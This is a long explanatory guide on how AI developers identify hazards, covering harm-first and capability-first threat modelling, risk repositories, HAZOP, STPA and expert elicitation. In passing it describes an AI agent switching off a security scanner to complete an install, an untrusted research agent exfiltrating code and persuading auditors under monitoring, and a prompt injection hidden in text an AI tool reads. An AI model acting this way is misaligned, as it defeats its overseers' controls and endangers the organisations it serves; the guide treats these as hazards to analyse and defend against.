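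A capability-first team would start from what the agent can do: read the news, compare banks, log in to an account and make payments. The team would quickly think of transfers to the wrong person, thieves who plant false instructions on a web page, and money laundering. It would also learn early how fast the agent acts and what permissions it has. But if the team tests one agent with one account, moving savings out of a troubled bank looks like good service. The team would discover the bank run only if somebody asked what happens when a million customers' agents do the same thing on the same morning.

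A harm-first team would start from the collapse of a large bank and ask bank supervisors how it could happen. They would bring up cash reserves, deposit insurance and the danger of many customers reacting to the same news. The team could then ask whether AI agents would make customers react faster and more alike. However, this only works if the team thinks of banks in the first place. The team also has little reason to look for quirks of a particular model, such as a tendency to treat an unreliable website as reliable, that could make all the agents withdraw deposits in response to the same false story.

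Starting from an actor could make the harm-first team even more likely to miss the hazard. If it asks who would want to destroy a bank, it may settle on a hostile government that spreads rumours. The team would then test how well the model writes convincing lies, and might never examine the agents that ordinary customers use.

Under large-scale scams, Meta's framework lists "automated financial operations", in which a model moves money through chains of accounts while avoiding controls on money laundering. The agents in the bank run also move money between accounts, but Meta arrived at its entry by thinking about fraud. A matching test would therefore measure how well a model hides stolen money, and would not show how honest customers' agents respond to a rumour.

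Even if somebody proposed the bank run at a workshop, it might not be selected. A team could simulate it, and the effects would be immediate. Whether it is net new depends on how it is described, because bank runs happen without AI, though perhaps not within minutes and without any customer deciding to withdraw. It may also be too small. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The bank's failure alone would probably fall short of that threshold, but a panic that spread to other banks might meet it.

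### Arguments for each direction

Meta argued in 2025 that harms are a more durable starting point because capabilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes people want to prevent stay much the same. Meta's later revision partly supports this. One of its 2025 outcomes, the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network, was closer to a capability than a harm, and in 2026 Meta replaced it with a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The new wording may last longer because it describes damage rather than a technical feat.

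Meta also argued that starting from outcomes directs effort to the most urgent risks and avoids treating a model as dangerous merely because it has a certain capability. The second point is fair for a capability such as advanced chemistry, which helps far more students than people trying to make poisons. But a team that concentrates on the most urgent known outcomes has less time for unfamiliar ones.

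A harm-first search can find only harms that someone can already imagine, and people find it easiest to imagine what has happened before. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes threat modelling that typically begins with the most severe potential outcomes. It suggests studying past attacks as one way to find them, such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, two malicious programs that spread from computer to computer. These cases help a team prepare for the next fast-spreading attack, but they are unlikely to prompt anyone to consider harms involving savings accounts.

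Meta's first list had a gap of this kind. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy criticised it for covering only misuse and ignoring how AI agents could lead to catastrophe. Meta had considered how "various actors" might use or misuse a model, which draws attention away from harm a model causes without a human attacker. In 2026 the company added loss of control as a full category and listed AI-controlled machinery as an emerging concern. Loss of control was already a known risk by then, since OpenAI had tracked model autonomy from 2023.

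Meta acknowledges that it can't anticipate every scenario. Its plausibility criterion makes unfamiliar hazards even harder to include, because no one can simulate a path to harm when a worry is reasonable but vague.

The best argument for starting from capabilities is that a team doesn't need to foresee the harm. A test for autonomy could reveal the risk of a scenario that nobody had written down, as long as the scenario required autonomy. OpenAI's tripwires only partly have this advantage. The company chose them by thinking about scenarios it could already envision, so a hazard that depends on some other ability wouldn't set off any of them.

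Without a harm in mind, though, a team that starts from capabilities doesn't know when to stop looking. The EU Code lists fourteen capabilities among its sources of risk, which gives the team 469 items to consider: 14 single capabilities, 91 pairs and 364 groups of three. At an hour per item, one person would need about twelve weeks, and longer to consider who uses the model and where. In practice the team will stop when it runs out of time, so the order of the items will affect what it finds.

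A capability-first team is also likely to pass over ordinary abilities, such as making a bank transfer, because it looks for what is new or impressive. In the bank example, the danger grows with the number of agents, so it can increase even if the model doesn't change.

Few developers promise to search for risks beyond familiar categories, whether they start from capabilities or from harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, and most scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The median score for risk identification overall was 16 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored only 47 per cent. These scores measure written commitments, so some companies may search more widely than they promise.

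### Hazards that need another starting point

A model's propensities can differ from its capabilities. For example, it might be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. To find propensities, a team can start from a description of how the model should behave and look for departures from it. Meta has promised to publish such a description, called a *model spec*, and to test its models against it. The team could add any repeated departure to its list of candidate hazards before anyone knows what harm it might cause. Google also considers propensities when it identifies risks.

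For loss of control, Meta departs from its usual method. It considers many of the eventual harms unforeseeable, so it starts from the means by which people control models now and asks how these could fail. It currently covers two of them: understanding a model before release and monitoring it in operation. Meta's research suggested that many paths to loss of control involve the failure of the same few mechanisms, so a team can prepare for harms it can't describe. However, Meta has to assume that a model which no longer performs as intended would eventually cause a catastrophe. The approach also wouldn't reveal the bank run, because every agent stays under its owner's control.

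When the danger comes from many models acting at once, a team can start from a map of how people use them. The map would show how many copies are running, who instructs them, which information they all read and which limited resource they all depend on, such as a bank's cash. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta evaluated a system that coordinates several agents, using the company's three established risk domains. Testing agents that work together is not a substitute for the map, because agents that belong to different customers and never communicate can still drain a bank's cash.

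Slow social effects are hard to track with a framework built around sudden disasters. Meta leaves gradual harms that don't meet its criteria to other safety processes. Yet one threat it is still researching is that people who depend on AI for supervision may lose the skill to do it themselves. No single event would mark that loss. A team could start from something worth preserving, such as auditors' ability to find errors unaided, and measure it before the model arrives and every year afterward. This would detect the harm only after it had begun, but possibly early enough to reverse it.

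### Combining the searches and checking the records

A developer could have two groups search for hazards separately. One would start from harms without seeing the model's test results, so that the results don't narrow its thinking. The other would start from the test results and from forecasts of what the next models will do. They would then exchange lists, and the harm group would look for ways each listed capability could do damage while the capability group checked whether a model could do what each harm requires. Finally, both groups would go through the map of how people use the model, where they would have the best chance of noticing the bank run.

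The capability group also needs a rule for when to stop. A fixed number of hours is arbitrary, but it is easy to record and makes clear how much the group left unexamined. Stopping when the group runs out of new ideas is less informative, because it may have run out only because its members share the same background.

A reviewer usually can't tell from a finished threat model whether the team started from capabilities or from harms, because a team that thought of the disaster first may still have written the path as starting with the model. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes mapping paths from models to severe outcomes, but the exercise moves from broad catastrophic contexts to specific outcomes.

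A team's working papers can show whether it started from capabilities or from harms. A reviewer can check which of the two the earliest dated draft lists, and what question the team asked its experts. The choice of experts is also evidence, because a team that starts from a harm such as a banking collapse will probably invite someone who knows about banking.

The most useful records are of searches that found no hazard to track. A team that starts from harms should have considered some to which it thinks AI would add little. Meta, for example, considered nuclear weapons and concluded that expert information from a model does not remove the main obstacle, which is obtaining the materials. A team that starts from capabilities should have examined some for which it could find no serious harm. A developer with no such searches may have copied its list of hazards from another company's framework.

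## Compiling candidate hazards from literature, taxonomies and incident records

Others have already described many of the hazards a developer needs to consider, so a team should read widely before it tries to identify new ones. But a team that only copies an existing list may miss hazards the list omits, so it also needs prompts that make it look at its own product from unfamiliar angles.

### Searching the literature

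The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks taken from published classifications. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, explain in detail how they built it, which makes their search a useful model. They searched for records that contained at least one term from each of three groups: words for AI, words for danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard") and words for the kind of document they wanted ("framework", "taxonomy" or "review"). They ran the search in April 2024 on an academic database and seven preprint servers, which host papers that often haven't yet been peer reviewed.

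A developer would need different search terms, because it is looking for hazards rather than classifications. For example, a company about to release an AI agent that installs software updates for 40,000 businesses might combine "AI agent" or "automatic update" with "failure", "accident", "misuse" or "near miss". It should also search other developers' test reports, security bulletins and regulators' accident investigations.

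The team should write its inclusion rule before it starts reading. The rule might be to include any document that describes how a similar system could harm people outside the company. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that covered a single sector or weren't in English. These limits suited a general catalogue, but a developer that copied them could miss many hazards. The bank run in the previous section, for example, would probably appear first in a report about finance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends catalogues from particular sectors for this reason, and cites one by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

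A broad search can return more records than a team can read. Slattery and colleagues had 17,288, which software ranked by likely relevance, and they stopped after screening 7,945. Their stopping conditions included reaching fifty irrelevant records in a row and finding four key papers they already knew about. One of the four was still missing, with several thousand records ranked ahead of it, until they switched to a different ranking model, which placed it in the first two. A developer can run the same check by choosing a few known hazards in advance and seeing whether its search finds them.

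A team that relies on a database search alone, even a careful one, will probably miss many of the documents it needs. The repository now draws on 74 documents. The original database search supplied 21, Slattery and colleagues found another 13 by following citations, and experts and other contributors recommended the remaining 40.

### Merging, dropping and searching again

Different documents use the same word for different hazards. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or a government using AI to watch people. Documents also use different names for the same hazard. A team should merge two entries only if they describe the same source, route and harm, and should keep both original wordings so that someone can separate them later.

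Some entries are too vague to use. Slattery and colleagues, for example, found "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to classify. Instead of deleting such an entry, a developer can ask the team which institutions depend on the product and how it could damage them.

For each candidate it drops, the team should record the reason, the date, who decided and what would make the team reconsider. The update agent's record might include this entry: "The head of security dropped 'agent guesses an administrator's password' on 12 October because the agent already has administrator access. We will reconsider it if we remove that access." If the team drops a candidate because the risk is negligible, it can apply Campos and colleagues' stricter rule and cite the scientific agreement.

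The record should also give a date for the next search. A developer that has to update its Model Report every six months under the EU Code could reasonably search on the same schedule. The team should search sooner if the product gains a new tool, a new group of customers or a more capable model.

### What the MIT repository contains

The March 2026 version of Slattery and colleagues' paper counts 1,725 risks in their database. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The number of different hazards is smaller, because the researchers kept each document's own categories and wording. If ten documents mention biased hiring software, the database can contain ten entries for it. It also includes both broad categories and the narrower ones within them.

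The researchers sort the entries using two taxonomies. The *causal taxonomy* classifies a risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The *domain taxonomy* classifies it by the kind of hazard or harm, using seven domains and twenty-four subdomains. For each taxonomy, the researchers started from an existing classification and revised it until all the relevant risks they had collected fitted.

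The table below shows how many of the documents mention each domain, and how many mention the least common subdomain within it.

| Domain | Documents that mention it | Least common subdomain | Documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | AI welfare and rights | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% |
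| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Security weaknesses in AI systems | 34% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% |
| Misinformation | 47% | Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |

The average document covers eight of the twenty-four subdomains, and the broadest covers twenty. A team that relies on one published classification will therefore miss groups of hazards that other researchers have described. Risks from interactions between AI systems, such as the agents in the bank run, appear in only 7 per cent of the documents.

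These figures measure how often hazards are written about, not how likely or severe they are, which the repository doesn't record. For example, 62 per cent of the risks occur after deployment and 13 per cent before it. Unintentional harm by an AI system before deployment accounts for about 2 per cent, and intentional harm before deployment for even less. Yet the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. A developer that used the number of entries to decide where to look would have spent little time on accidents during testing.

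The repository includes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed synthesis of research on advanced AI. It doesn't include the 2026 edition, because the latest round of additions ended in December 2025. Developers should read such reports directly even when the repository includes them, because a synthesis discusses the evidence for a hazard, while the repository mainly supplies names and short descriptions.

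### Learning from incidents

Incident databases record harm that has already happened or nearly happened. Ziosi and colleagues point developers to the AI Incident Database and to the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, also has an AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reported incidents by factors including risk domain, cause, severity and alleged developer.

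Many of these databases depend on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the incidents in them may be those that attracted the most attention, not necessarily the most common or harmful. Suppose that in one year AI systems insult 1,000 customers and wrongly refuse benefits to 1,000 other people. Customers might report one insult in ten, while people refused benefits might report only one refusal in a hundred, since most never learn that a computer made the decision. The database would then contain 100 insults and 10 refusals.

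This bias can pass from incident databases into the literature. Two of the nine documents added to the repository in December 2025 are classifications based on real incidents. One uses 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and the other uses 135 incidents involving chatbots. If a team finds the same hazard in an incident database and in one of these classifications, both entries may be based on the same news story.

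Security researchers report some weaknesses before anyone is harmed. AVID, a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, added 277 reports in a recent release and now covers agents and groups of agents. In one report, instructions hidden in text that an AI tool was reading could make the tool run an attacker's code. This would be relevant to the team with the update agent, because its agent reads notes that strangers write about their software.

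A team can also compare what researchers predict with what has happened. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool that links the repository's risks with incidents and governance documents. If a subdomain has many predicted risks but few incidents, the harm may be rare or hard for victims to notice. The team should find out which before dropping the hazard.

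### Guide words

Engineers in the chemical industry have long used *hazard and operability studies*, or HAZOP, to find problems they would otherwise overlook. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines HAZOP as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment, or prevent efficient operation. A team divides the process into steps and applies a fixed set of *guide words*, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each step. For a pump that should move 100 litres a minute, the team would apply "more" by asking what could make the pump move 200 and what would happen then.

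Here are six guide words applied to one step in the update agent's work, the installation of an update:

| Guide word | What the agent does | Candidate hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | It stops installing updates after one of them fails | Known security flaws stay open on thousands of networks |
| More | It installs every update it can find | It installs malicious software that an attacker has published as an update |
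| Part of | It installs half of a linked set of updates | Programs that depend on each other stop working |
| Early | Every copy installs an update within minutes of its release | A faulty update disables thousands of companies before its maker can withdraw it |
| Reverse | It removes a security fix that caused an error | Attackers can use the old flaw again |
| Other than | It installs a program with almost the same name | An attacker's program runs with administrator rights |

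The number of questions is manageable. If the agent's job has eight steps and the team uses six guide words, the team has forty-eight questions to discuss, which takes four hours at five minutes each. The *structured what-if technique* (SWIFT) is a looser method that combines broader prompts, such as "timing" and "amount", with questions that begin "what if".

HAZOP works best when everybody agrees on what a process should do. The update agent has a clear job, but the general-purpose model underneath it might also write poetry or plan experiments. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods like HAZOP can work poorly for AI systems because engineers developed them for more predictable machinery with clear limits. A developer can still use HAZOP on its most important products, one at a time, but will learn little about uses it hasn't thought of.

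Guide words also direct attention to departures from the plan, but in the bank run every agent followed its plan. The team could have found that hazard by applying "more" to the number of agents acting at once instead of to a single transfer. Guide words are therefore worth applying to the whole deployment, including the number of copies and how fast they act.

### Going through a system aspect by aspect

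Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method that also covers harm from systems that work well. Their *aspect-oriented hazard analysis* divides the characteristics of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories:

- **capabilities**, meaning the tasks the system can perform
- **domain knowledge**, such as expertise in biology or computer security
- **affordances**, meaning the inputs, settings and connections that let the system act
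- **impact domains**, meaning the parts of the world where its effects occur

Each category branches into groups, individual aspects, clusters of hazards and specific hazards. The specific hazards listed are only examples, and the team has to add those that fit its own system. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) contrasts this approach with starting from often-discussed scenarios.

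The team then examines the aspects in three ways. In *bottleneck analysis*, it imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system and leaves the others unchanged. For the update agent, the team might choose the ability to understand code. A very capable agent could compare the old and new versions of a program and work out which flaw the update repairs. Anyone who took control of the agent could then attack companies that hadn't yet installed the update. The team could next choose hospital care, an impact domain, and ask what would happen if most of a country's hospitals came to depend on the agent.

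*Competence-incompetence analysis* distinguishes the harm an AI system causes by succeeding at a task from the harm it causes by failing. An incompetent agent might misread a version number and install the wrong program. A competent one might notice that a security scanner is blocking an update and switch it off to complete the installation, leaving the network exposed. Ordinary tests would catch the first problem more easily, because in the second case the task appears to have been completed correctly. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competent systems to cause the larger harms.

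In *aspect interaction analysis*, the team considers aspects in combination. For example, knowledge of industrial machinery may be harmless in an agent that only answers questions, and administrator access may be acceptable in one that only updates office software. But an agent with both could change the controls of a water treatment plant.

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth and accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They say the method can reveal risks that people understand but have overlooked, and risks that people suspect but don't yet understand. This is a more modest aim than finding hazards that nobody suspects. The method also depends on the team's imagination, because the team has to guess "the highest plausible level" of an ability.

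### A coverage grid

A team can arrange the candidates from its reading and its prompts in a grid to see where it hasn't looked. The grid below uses the EU Code's five types of risk as rows and its main kinds of risk source as columns. The entries come from the exercises above, except for the loss of skilled staff, which the team might take from the literature.

| Type of risk | Capabilities | Propensities | Access | Setting |
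|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | ? | ? | ? | Most hospitals depend on one agent |
| Safety | Agent installs the wrong program on factory machines | Agent removes a fix that caused an error | Agent can change the controls of a water plant | ? |
| Public security | Agent works out how to attack companies that haven't updated | Agent switches off a security scanner | Attacker's program gets administrator rights | Faulty update disables thousands of companies at once |
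| Fundamental rights | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Society as a whole | ? | ? | ? | Companies no longer employ people who can maintain their systems |

Eleven of the twenty cells are empty, and the team should turn each one into a question. For fundamental rights and access, it could ask what personal information the agent can reach. An agent with administrator access can often read employees' emails and might copy some into an error report that it sends to the developer, which would be a new candidate hazard. For public health and capabilities, the team could ask a hospital engineer how the agent might harm patients when no attacker is involved. The engineer might answer that the agent could delete an old program that looks unused but sends test results to the wards.

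Some cells will stay empty, and the team should write down why. If a whole row is empty, as the fundamental rights row is here, the team probably included only security engineers. They could leave that row for a colleague who knows privacy or employment law.

A filled cell can be more misleading than an empty one, because a team may stop looking after the first entry. For example, the cell for public security and access contains one route to administrator rights, but hidden instructions in an update's notes could provide another. Numbering the routes in each cell and recording which ones the developer has tested would make such gaps visible.

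### How ready-made lists mislead

Developers who start from the same list of hazards are likely to miss the same ones. Campos and colleagues suggest two resources for known risks: a 2022 classification by Weidinger and colleagues, and the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues adapted the repository's domain taxonomy from Weidinger's, so consulting both does not give a team two independent checks. Weidinger worked at DeepMind, so one developer's view of the risks has influenced a list that its competitors use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists other work based on its taxonomies, including a framework of controls and a governance toolkit.

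A common list makes it easier to compare companies, but a team that starts from one may copy its gaps. To avoid this while still using the list, the team can work through its guide words and aspects before opening the repository, then compare the results. The candidates that appear only on the team's own list are what the exercise added. If there are none, the team may have reproduced headings it already knew.

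Published lists also lag behind the models. Somebody has to notice a hazard, write about it and include it in a classification before the repository's researchers can add it. A UK government paper on the risks of frontier AI came out in 2023 but entered the repository only in December 2025, after developers had released several more generations of models. Recent test reports and vulnerability databases can shorten the delay, but the faults they describe are more isolated, so the team has to work out what serious harm could follow.

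A broad heading can also hide a gap. More than three-quarters of the documents in the repository mention AI system safety, but hardly any mention interactions between AI systems. The same can happen within a subdomain. Slattery and colleagues' description of multi-agent risks includes both secret cooperation between agents and failures that spread from one system to another. A bank could test its agents for secret cooperation, find none and mark "multi-agent risks" as covered, even though a bank run could still happen without cooperation. To avoid this mistake, the bank's developer would have to mark each route as covered separately and leave the heading open until every route under it has been tested.

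## Breaking hazards into pathways and consulting experts

To check that it has covered each route to a harm, a developer first breaks the hazard into *pathways*, the sequences of steps that lead from the hazard to the harm. It can then test or guard against each step. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems. Company frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that none describes a structured method in any detail.

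### Five ways to draw a pathway

Engineers in other industries use fault trees, event trees, fishbone diagrams and two other methods, each suited to a different question.

| Method | What the team draws | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | A harm at the top, with the combinations of causes that could produce it below | What would have to go wrong for this harm to occur? |
| Event tree | Something going wrong, then a branch for each safeguard that might work or fail | What could happen next? |
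| Bow-tie diagram | A dangerous event in the middle, causes on the left, consequences on the right, and safeguards along the lines | Which safeguards prevent the event or limit the damage, and where is there none? |
| Fishbone diagram | A harmful event at the head, with possible causes grouped along the bones | What kinds of cause have we not considered? |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Who or what gives instructions, to whom, and what information comes back | How could an instruction cause harm even if every part works? |

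In a fault tree, the team joins causes with "and" if the harm requires all of them, and with "or" if any one is enough. Suppose the update agent from the previous section works for a hospital, and the harm is that doctors can't see test results for a day. This requires that the results program stops working *and* the staff can't restore it. The program could stop because an update is faulty *or* because the agent installs only half of a linked set. The team can use the finished tree to find the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the harm.

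An event tree for the same hospital would start with the faulty update and trace its possible consequences. Engineers often use the two trees together. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale example was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure at a nuclear plant.

### How drawing the steps can reveal a hazard

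The first branch of the hospital's event tree covers whether the agent would notice that the results program had stopped, and the second covers whether the staff could go back to the old version. To fill in the second branch, the team asks an engineer where the hospital keeps old versions and learns that the agent deletes them every night to free disk space.

By deleting old files, the agent removes the hospital's means of recovering from any bad update or from an attack that damages its programs. The team hadn't listed this hazard because deleting old files does no harm by itself. The team found it because they had to work out what the recovery step depended on.

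The discovery also changes the size of the risk. If one update in a hundred is faulty, the staff fail to restore an old version one time in a hundred, and the two failures are unrelated, the hospital loses its results after one update in ten thousand. But if the agent has already deleted the old version, every faulty update causes the loss, so the loss is a hundred times more likely.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it. They point out that small steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But each division forces the team to choose particular mechanisms, and it will inevitably leave some out. An expert who estimates how often attackers get into a network can draw on experience of many methods, including some the team would have left out.

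### STPA and its trial on frontier AI

A fault tree works best when harm comes from something breaking. STPA is for systems in which people, software and organisations can each do their job as designed and still cause harm together. Mylius follows the four stages in Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives instructions and what feedback they receive. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
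3. For each instruction, it considers four possibilities: nobody gives the instruction, somebody gives it when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. For each instruction that could be unsafe, it works out why this might happen.

Mylius applied these stages to an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The danger is that the agent sends confidential code outside the company. Human auditors, a less capable AI model and automatic checks monitor it. The set-up came from Korbak and colleagues (2025), who sketched how a developer might argue that such an arrangement is safe. Mylius took a list of eighteen hazards as given, concentrated on one, and traced four unsafe instructions back to their causes.

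Some of the causes were technical. For example, a bug could stop a command from clearing the agent's memory, and nobody would know because nothing checked the result. Others involved people. Staff might detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown because the company wanted to finish urgent research and the security team lacked the authority to insist. The agent might also persuade an auditor that suspicious work was harmless. A team that looked only for broken parts would probably overlook the delayed shutdown, because the shutdown mechanism works.

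Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence is thin, because Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive and no second team analysed the same system without STPA. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Because he started from a ready-made list of hazards, the exercise tested how well STPA finds new causes of known hazards, which is easier than finding new hazards.

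He recommends that a company try STPA on one threat model, record the cost and count the new scenarios it finds. Google ran a similar pilot on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

STPA could reveal the bank run described earlier, in which every agent follows its owner's instructions. A transfer that is sensible on most days but harmful one morning is an instruction given at the wrong time. But the team would notice this only if its diagram included the bank and many customers' agents, because the transfer would look safe at any time in a diagram of one customer and one agent.

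### Asking experts step by step

Once a team has drawn a pathway, it often has no data on how likely each step is. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of getting estimates from specialists. It usually goes like this:

1. Choose a panel that covers the whole pathway. For biological risk, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends biosecurity experts who can relate test results to the real world, weapons experts who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence.
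2. Ask about one quantity at a time, in words that leave little room for interpretation. "Is an attack likely?" is a poor question. "Of 100 attempts by an experienced criminal group, how many would get past this step?" is better.
3. Collect each expert's estimate and reasons privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person.
4. Show the experts one another's answers and reasons.
5. Let them revise their estimates.
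6. Combine the revised estimates, usually by averaging, and keep a record of how far apart they were.

In the *Delphi method*, experts are anonymous and exchange written reasons over several rounds. This reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform. It also removes disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently. The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified version in which experts estimate privately, discuss their estimates as a group, and then estimate again.

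In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated the MIT repository's twenty-four risk subdomains. For eighteen of them, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody introduced further safeguards against AI risks. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The study is useful for deciding which of these risks to examine first, but the experts could not rate hazards outside the twenty-four subdomains.

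Open questions, such as "How else could this harm occur?", are the most useful for identifying hazards, and the team should ask them before showing the experts any diagram. Murray and colleagues warn that people who review a finished risk model may stay close to it, and suggest that several experts could each build their own and then reconcile the results. A pathway that only one expert drew may be a mistake or something the others missed, so the team should discuss it before removing it. The choice of panel also matters because outsiders may name hazards that the developer's own staff wouldn't.

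### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

SaferAI, the organisation behind Campos and colleagues' procedure, has published the most detailed application of these methods to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. Each model combines a type of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, with a type of target and a type of attack. The team chose combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI. Meta's published threat scenarios describe similar pathways but don't include estimates.

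Every risk model has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into up to fourteen general steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They used past incidents and expert reviews to estimate each factor for attackers without AI. Then they estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems of a given difficulty from two public security tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

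Murray and colleagues approached forty-three cybersecurity experts for the second set of estimates, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one of the nine models, on attacks in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand payment (ransomware). Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving ranges and reasons for the fifty estimates, and then revise them after a group discussion.

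This takes weeks or months, so the team used AI estimators for the other eight models. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected annual damage. In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI estimators' view that current tools would slow skilled attackers. But the estimators also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI. This lowered the averages, so some of the fall may be an artefact of the method.

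Only the ransomware model for small companies allows a direct comparison between human and AI estimates. The AI probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but the AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. When Murray and colleagues combined all the factors, the human estimates gave much larger increases in total damage than the AI estimates did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The AI estimates were also closer together, perhaps because one AI model simulated all five experts. If the same pattern holds for the other eight risk models, they may understate the danger.

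Close agreement among human experts can be misleading too, because experts are often *overconfident*, meaning that they give ranges that are too narrow. If an expert gives ten ranges and is 80 per cent sure of each, about eight should contain the true value. In the IDEA protocol, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the range contains the true value. Murray and colleagues cite Hemming and colleagues' 2018 work for the claim that this reduces overconfidence. They couldn't check the claim in their own study because nobody knows the true values.

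A cautious expert might give a wider range when their estimate is far from the group's average. The experts were scored on how closely the width of their ranges matched their distance from that average, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Their scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group.

In another check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer. The check also tested whether he could spot a wrong number, and a missing pathway might have been harder to spot.

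Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The models assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, and they don't include improvements in defence. The AI systems they describe are also a year old.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) proposes the same approach for biological risk. Biosecurity experts have no database comparable to the decades of incident records that cybersecurity experts can consult, and they must reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper therefore recommends training experts to judge their own uncertainty and giving them a structured way to disagree.

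### Multiplying the steps

The calculation behind such models is simple. Imagine twenty criminal groups that each make five attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and each probability applies only to attempts that got through the step before. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is:

20 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1

Of the 100 attempts, 50 get past the first step, 10 past the second and 1 past the third. Now suppose an AI model raises the middle probability from 0.2 to 0.6:

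20 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3

The model tripled the number of successful attacks by helping with a single step. If it had instead raised the first probability by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.9, there would be only 1.8 successes a year. Developers can use such comparisons to decide which step to test first.

Small errors also multiply. If each of the original three probabilities could be half or double the estimate, the number of successful attacks could range from one every eight years to eight a year. The total would reach these extremes only if all three estimates were off by that much in the same direction. Murray and colleagues therefore have a computer draw values from the experts' ranges many times to show how the totals are distributed.

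Unlike errors in the estimates, which are at least visible as a wide range, a missing pathway doesn't show up in the result. Suppose that criminals can also trick customers' own AI agents into letting them in, and that this works ten times a year. If nobody has drawn that pathway, the estimated total is three attacks a year when the true total is thirteen. The panel can't correct this by improving its estimates for the three original steps.

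Engineers can include a *leak* term, an allowance for causes that aren't in the diagram. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't covered every path, but set this term to zero for simplicity. Choosing a better value is difficult because the team would have to estimate how much is contributed by causes it hasn't identified.

A more practical check is to ask the experts for a total before they see the diagram. If they expect about eight successful attacks a year and the pathways add up to three, the team can ask them what accounts for the other five. The experts may have guessed too high, but one of them may have been thinking of a pathway that the diagram omits.

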